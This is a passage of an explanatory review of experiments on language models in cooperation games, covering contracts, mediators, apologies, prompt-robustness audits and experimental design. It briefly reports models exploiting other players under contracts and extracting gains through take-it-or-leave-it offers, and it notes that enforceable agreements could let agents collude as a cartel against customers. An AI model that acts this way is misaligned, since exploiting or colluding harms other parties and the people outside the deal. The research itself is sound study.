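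Players voted on the proposed contracts, so one good proposal was usually enough. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70–90% of the time, and all players then signed the winning contract even more often. Mediators were less successful, partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to them. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as the dominant strategy but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

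Signing a contract did not always benefit the signer. Under contracts, the two Gemini models averaged scores of 1.06 and 1.14, above the score of 1 for full cooperation. Full cooperation gives the highest total payoff in these games, so the excess must have come from other players' payoffs. Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game, less than the 1 point it would have received if everyone defected, though its results varied widely between repeats. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. This problem mostly disappeared once GPT-4o and Qwen, which occasionally defected, became rare.

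Contracts can also complicate an easy problem. Tewolde and colleagues added a stag hunt as a check, and contracts were the only mechanism under which GPT-4o and Qwen still often failed to coordinate on the stag.

### Contracts that models negotiate in conversation

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate contracts more complicated than CoopEval's short lists of payments. Two copies of a model cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so they often need each other's help. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each chip left over earns 5. The six models included GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Llama 4, and most played each board only once.

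Without a contract, players could promise to spend chips on each other's future steps but didn't have to keep their promises. They failed to keep them 32% of the time on average, sometimes because they lacked the chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Haiku to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players agree beforehand on which squares each would cover for the other. In one version, a judge model turned the agreement into code that transferred the chips automatically. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the judge reread the conversation at every turn to decide whether the agreement applied to a move. On boards where both players needed help, both reached the goal in 79% of games with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with contracts in ordinary language.

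Worse terms don't explain the difference, because ordinary-language and coded contracts both covered about 1.3 squares per player on average. Each player needed help with two squares, so players still had to trade, and those with ordinary-language contracts traded much less. They relied on the contract even though it wasn't enough to get them to the goal, citing it in 94% of their refusals to trade, compared with 74% for players with coded contracts.

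### Who agrees to a contract

Players accepted 86% of the contracts in this experiment, but each player's gain depended on its bargaining position. On some boards, one player could reach the goal alone while the other needed help. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A stronger player that understood its position well would ask for something in return.

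A third type of contract made this possible by letting players promise each other some of their points for reaching the goal. On these unequal boards, 39% of such contracts (74% for the Qwen models) gave points to only one player. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers gained a net 7.4 points on average.

In groups, a player may gain most by staying out of a contract that the others sign. In the earlier public goods game with four players and 20 credits each, everyone gets 32 if all four bind themselves to contribute everything. If only three do, each of them gets 24 and the outsider gets 44. CoopEval removes this incentive by requiring everyone to sign for the contract to take effect, so a player who refuses gets 20 instead of 32. But this works only if the players are committed to the rule. After one player refuses, the other three would do better by signing a contract among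 themselves, which gives them 24 each instead of 20, and a player who expects them to do so has a reason to refuse.

It is also an equilibrium for every player to reject the contract and then defect, because signing makes no difference if you expect another player to reject it. Players can't always solve this problem by making separate offers. Tewolde and colleagues cite a result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that one-sided promises of payment do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

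### Who enforces it

In all these experiments, the researchers' program made the agreed payments. Willis and colleagues suggest that, outside the laboratory, courts could enforce such payments for people and companies, and smart contracts (programs that execute automatically when certain conditions hold) could do so for some financial dealings. They also discuss having agents submit programs that inspect one another before the game and then act for them.

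*Conditional Recall* (2025) notes weaknesses in each approach: legal contracts leave cases out and are expensive to enforce, somebody may change a program after the other side has inspected it, and a mediator may have interests of its own. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) says that being able to simulate another agent can help two distrustful agents cooperate, but can also make new threats possible.

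Unenforced payments are a weaker tool. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, told pairs of identical models how a previous round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended, let them apologise and offer compensation, and then asked for their next move. When one player had defected against a cooperator, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro pairs cooperated mutually after an apology with compensation, but Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3 pairs did not. Compensation for the last round does not change a selfish player's incentive to defect in the next one, because the payment does not depend on the next move.

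Like the coco value, reward exchange and payment contracts work only if players can transfer their payoffs. An agent rewarded for satisfied customers, for example, can't transfer some of that satisfaction to another agent. A mediator doesn't require transferable payoffs, but the players must be able to let it act for them.

An enforceable agreement can also harm everyone outside it. If the two firms in the quantity market signed a reward-exchange contract with *s* = 0.5, they would cut output to the joint optimum, and their customers would lose more than the firms gained. Any mechanism that reliably makes selfish agents cooperate would also work for a cartel, and Tewolde and colleagues warn of such collusion.

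## What can distort the measurements, and how to design a sound experiment

Suppose a model cooperates in 40% of rounds with one payoff matrix and 60% with another. We can attribute the difference to the payoffs only if nothing else changed and the difference is larger than chance would produce. It should also persist when the prompt changes in ways irrelevant to the game, such as a new layout. Many experiments use a single prompt, which makes this impossible to check.

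### Changes to the prompt that leave the payoffs alone

Jinyi Ye, Lei Cao, Ding Chen and Emilio Ferrara tested the effect of such changes in two robustness audits, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* and the more detailed *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. In both, the payoffs stayed at 5, 3, 1 and 0, games lasted ten rounds, and each condition had 30 runs. A model played either a copy of itself or one of four fixed programs.

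The researchers changed one part of the prompt at a time. The persona told the model to maximise its long-term payoff, look for exploitable patterns and stay competitive, and was written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. The game's description used standard terms, moral ones ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit"), or the language of risk. The record of past rounds was a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The next table shows how many percentage points each change shifted self-play cooperation in the second audit.

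| Change | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: paragraph to list | −78 | −1 | −36 | −75 |
| Persona: paragraph to table | −14 | −8 | −36 | −1 |
| Game: standard to moral terms | +1 | +2 | −9 | +19 |
| Game: standard to risk terms | +3 | −7 | −8 | +5 |
| Record: largest gap between formats | 3 | 1 | 14 | 6 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with the paragraph and 23% of the time with the list. The record's format mattered much less, and the differences it made were statistically significant only for GPT-5.2.

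The versions aren't perfectly equivalent, because the paragraph mentions staying competitive in passing, while the list and the table make it a separate instruction. This difference can't explain GPT-5.2's result, because its cooperation differed by 74 points between the list and the table, which use almost the same words. It might explain Gemini's result, which was the same for the list and the table. The risk version also misdescribes the game by calling cooperation safer, when defecting guarantees at least 1 point in this matrix and cooperating can yield nothing.

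Neither audit varied the payoffs, so they show that cooperation levels are fragile but don't show whether payoff effects are. A model could cooperate far less when its persona is written as bullet points and still respond the same way to a higher temptation payoff. But the level of cooperation limits what an experiment can detect. If a model already cooperates 98% of the time, a larger reward for cooperation can raise that rate by at most two percentage points.

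### Does play between models amplify these shifts?

Ye and colleagues compared the shifts in self-play with those against fixed programs. For each program, they took the absolute change in the cooperation rate between two versions of the prompt, then averaged over the four programs to get $S_{\text{fixed}}$. The same change in self-play is $S_{\text{LLM}}$, and the measure is

$$A = S_{\text{LLM}} - S_{\text{fixed}}$$

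A positive A means that play between two copies amplifies the effect of the prompt, and a negative one means that it dampens it.

A single changed move can produce strong amplification. Suppose one version of a prompt makes a model play tit-for-tat, and another makes it defect in the first round and copy its partner from then on. Over ten rounds, the second version lowers the model's cooperation rate by 10 points against always-cooperate, always-defect and a random chooser. Against tit-for-tat, the rate drops by 50 points because the two players take turns defecting. The average drop across these four opponents is 20 points. In self-play, both players defect in round 1 and then copy each other's defections to the end, so cooperation drops from 100% to 0% and A is 0.8.

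For the change from paragraph to list, A was 0.48 for GPT-5.2 (0.75 in self-play minus 0.27 with programs), 0.46 for Claude, 0.29 for Gemini and −0.09 for DeepSeek. Self-play can also hide a shift. Changing the paragraph to a table altered GPT-5.2's cooperation with programs by 59 points on average, but its cooperation with a copy of itself by only 1.

That last result suggests that A may include the effect of differences between the prompts for self-play and those for games against programs, as well as the effect of the interaction. In the first audit, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round against always-cooperate with the table than with the paragraph, the largest gap these payoffs allow. With the table, it must have defected in every round, including the first, before it had seen any move. The same prompt should make it defect in the first round of self-play too, which would cap its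 cooperation there at 90%, but the second audit's figures put it at 97%. If the design was otherwise the same, the prompts probably differed between the two settings. One known difference is that the record refers to an "opponent" in games against programs and to the "other agent" in self-play.

### What an average can hide

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeated a large human experiment with language models in place of people. Each player had a place in a network and, in each round, chose one action to use with all its neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7 per neighbour, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and everything else paid 0. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours. In the control versions, neighbours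 changed every round. The prompts called the actions GREEN and BROWN to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

The table shows average cooperation, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

| Network | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven network | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
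| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

The group averages are within 4 to 9 points of the human ones, and cooperation fell early and then levelled off in both. Selection partly explains this match, because the researchers tested nine open models on the grid and continued with the one closest to people, a version of Llama 4. The others cooperated at very different rates.

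The agents varied much less from one another than people did. In two of the four conditions, players that cooperated at random, all with the average human probability, matched the spread of human behaviour better than the models did, though they had the advantage of starting from the human average. People's chance of cooperating rose roughly in a straight line with the number of neighbours who had just cooperated, whereas on the grid, agents that had just defected became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours did.

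Two groups of agents with the same average cooperation rate may respond differently to the same change in payoffs. In one group, half the agents might always cooperate and half never, while in the other, every agent cooperates with a probability of 50%. Both groups average 50%, but a small change in the temptation to defect might affect only the second. A sound report therefore shows how cooperation varies between agents and between games, and how often agents cooperate after each kind of move by their partner.

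Labelling strategies doesn't solve the problem. In the payoff-scaling study, Huynh and colleagues sorted each agent's play into one of four classic rules. About 95% of the tit-for-tat labels went to agents whose moves didn't exactly fit any of the rules, so they warn that a label means only that an agent's play resembles the rule.

### Famous games and loaded words

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 simulation studies and gave six frontier models the instructions from each, asking what the study was testing. The models were right in 65% of cases overall, 84% for strategic games and social dilemmas, and 91% for public goods and shared resources. Older models were right in 51% of cases in a pilot, but it covered only 39 papers, so some of the increase may come from the choice of studies.

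A model that can name an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge when it plays. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos provide more direct evidence from four older open models. The three larger models cooperated in every round of the standard prisoner's dilemma when they answered without reasoning. They still cooperated at least 89% of the time after the researchers removed the game's name and changed every payoff *x* to 2*x* + 1. When the researchers replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", their cooperation rates fell to between 36% and 52%. In six newly generated dilemmas with neutral labels, the rates were between 0% and 39%.

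Much of the cooperation was therefore a response to a word. But even with neutral labels, the models were not good strategists. Across 48 generated games of various types, the best of the four models came close to an equilibrium in only 42%. Switching to neutral labels removes one distortion, but the experimenter still has to check that the model understands the game.

Training can also make the standard games a poor test. *GIFT* (2026) describes a method for training language models to play closer to equilibrium in matrix games, including the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. A model trained this way could play the equilibrium in a test because it was trained on similar games, which would tell us little about how it handles an unfamiliar conflict of interest. Disguising the test game may not solve this problem, because the method varies both the payoffs and the wording.

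### Payoffs that differ from their description

The game described in the prompt, which the model responds to, may differ from the one the researchers' program runs. *Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) reports this mismatch in its own pilot, in which 540 agents in groups of four drew on what the prompt described as a shared, regrowing stock. The program always granted requests in full, and the level of the stock affected nobody's payoff, so there was no dilemma.

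In one condition, each agent started with a reserve of 50 and paid 20 per period, so it had to take an average of at least 13.75 per period to survive all eight. Between 22% and 32% of agents ran out, depending on the model, although taking more would have hurt no one. Among the 60 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, the 13 that ran out had taken an average of 13.4, just below what they needed. This would look like inexplicable self-sacrifice to someone who saw only the program's payoffs. Downes and colleagues think the agents were following the dilemma in the description, though they can't rule out other explanations. Testing the program beforehand with a few scripted players, including a greedy one and a restrained one, would have shown that its payoffs didn't match the description.

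Prompts can also contain goals that compete with the payoffs. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, six models classified about half of the instructions as steering agents more than necessary, including those of every zero-sum study they could assess. The models agreed only moderately with human judges, so the exact share is uncertain. The personas in the two robustness audits have the same problem. If a model is instructed to find exploitable patterns and stay competitive, its cooperation rate does not measure its default behaviour.

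### Counting observations, and results that expire

Thirty ten-round games between two agents contain 600 decisions, but the decisions within a game are not independent, because one early defection can determine the rest of the game. If the true cooperation rate is 50%, treating all 600 decisions as independent gives a standard error of 2 percentage points. If every decision within a game is the same, there are effectively only 30 observations, and the standard error is 9 points. Ye and colleagues avoid this mistake by treating each run as one observation. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that some of their standard errors are too small because the calculations ignore the similarity between agents in a group.

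Results also depend on the model and may no longer apply once it is replaced. Switching from a paragraph to a list changed Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation by 78 points and DeepSeek V3.2's by 1, so neither result generalizes to language models as a whole.

Even findings for one named model can change between audits. Both audits also simulated a social network of 100 GPT-5.2 agents. In the first, showing agents more posts made them interact more with others who shared their views, while making them active more often had no significant effect. In the second, only making them active more often had a significant effect. The audits used different statistical tests, but the effect sizes also differed. On a scale where 0 means agents mix at random and 1 means they interact only with their own side, the effect of showing more posts fell from 0.030 to 0.001.

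### One payoff changes several things at once

Even with a perfect prompt, the payoffs themselves can confound an experiment. Suppose an experimenter raises R from 3 to 4 in the usual matrix to test whether agents cooperate more when their interests conflict less. This raises harmony from −0.69 to −0.47, but it also raises Rapoport's index from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers the continuation probability needed to sustain cooperation from 0.5 to 0.25. The gain from defecting against a cooperator falls from 2 points to 1, and the total from mutual cooperation rises from 6 to 8. If cooperation increases, any of these changes could be the reason.

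All three indices stay the same if we add a constant to every payoff or multiply every payoff by a positive number. Four payoffs therefore leave only two quantities we can vary independently, so no set of matrices can isolate all three indices. Well-chosen pairs of matrices can still separate the most important explanations.

| Version | T, R, P, S | Gain from defecting against a cooperator; a defector | Harmony | Rapoport's index | Continuation threshold |
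|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2; 1 | −0.69 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Only R raised | 5, 4, 1, 0 | 1; 1 | −0.47 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Same harmony, different incentives | 5, 4, 2, 0 | 1; 2 | −0.69 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Same incentives, higher harmony | 10, 8, 1, 0 | 2; 1 | −0.34 | 0.7 | 0.22 |
| Rescaled control | 50, 30, 10, 0 | 20; 10 | −0.69 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

The third version raises both R and P by 1. A difference from the baseline can't be due to harmony or Rapoport's index, so it must come from the incentives to defect or from the higher payoffs for matching choices. The fourth version gives each player 5 extra points whenever the *other* player cooperates. In a single round, a selfish player should ignore the change, while one that cares about the other player may cooperate more. This comparison works only in single rounds, because the bonus also lowers the continuation threshold in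 repeated play.

To study repetition, we can keep the baseline matrix and change only the probability of another round, for example from 0.3, below the threshold, to 0.7, above it. First moves give the cleanest comparison because agents make them before they have any history. Comparing whole games would mix the effect of the probability with the effect of playing more rounds.

### A design that keeps the explanations apart

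Such an experiment would run the baseline, the two separating matrices and the rescaled control in single rounds, then run the baseline matrix as a repeated game with each of the two continuation probabilities. Every condition would use the same prompts, with the goal stated in one neutral sentence, such as an instruction to earn as many points as possible for oneself. Four prompts would be a reasonable minimum, for example a paragraph and a list, each written in two versions with different pairs of neutral labels. Affonso also uses neutral letters and shuffles the order of the options in every round. Each letter should keep its meaning throughout a game, or the record becomes hard to follow.

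A sound experiment would test comprehension before any games by asking each model, in a separate conversation, for both players' payoffs in each of the four outcomes and for the better action against each choice by the other player. Asking during the game could prompt the model to calculate and so change how it plays. Models that fail should stay in the report, with their results shown separately. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) left out smaller models partly because they couldn't follow the rules or the format. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how models reason, but it would make models in general look more competent than they are. The same study draws payoffs at random between 0 and 10. Repeating each comparison with several random starting matrices would show whether a finding depends on the well-known payoff values.

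The rescaled control, which *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also uses, sets a minimum size for a believable effect. If multiplying every payoff by ten changes the cooperation rate by 15 percentage points, then a 10-point difference between two other matrices is weak evidence that the model responded to incentives.

Experiments on repeated games should include cross-play, in which different models play each other, as well as self-play. (In a single round, a model that knows nothing about its partner can't adapt to it.) In the experiments by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, the three larger models cooperated fully with copies of themselves and with one another, but pairing any of them with the smaller Llama-3-8B led to almost constant mutual defection, which self-play alone would have missed. Players should also swap roles, independently of the order in which the options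 are listed. In the battle of the sexes, eleven of the twelve mixed pairings settled mostly or entirely on the first player's favourite, which was also the first option listed, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the player's role or the option order mattered.

The number of games needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. In the worst case, each game counts as a single yes-or-no observation and cooperation is near 50%. Detecting a 10-point difference four times out of five then takes about 390 games per condition, so four prompts with 100 games each would be enough. Thirty games per condition would reliably detect only differences of about 36 points or more.

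Researchers should fix the analysis before the first game. Ye and colleagues propose an audit card with five steps: state the claim, list the changes that might affect it, register the tests and the results under which the claim would still hold, report the size and uncertainty of every shift, and limit the conclusion to the conditions tested. For a payoff experiment, researchers should also specify the main comparisons in the plan, treat the game as the unit of analysis, correct for the number of comparisons, and count unreadable replies separately instead of as defections.

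A suitable rule is to attribute the difference to the payoffs only if it has the same direction with all four prompts and is clearly larger than the shift in the rescaled control. If it appears with the list but not the paragraph, the finding applies only to that prompt. The report should give the exact model version, the date and the sampling settings, and publish the prompts and the program, so that others can rerun the experiment when the next model comes out.
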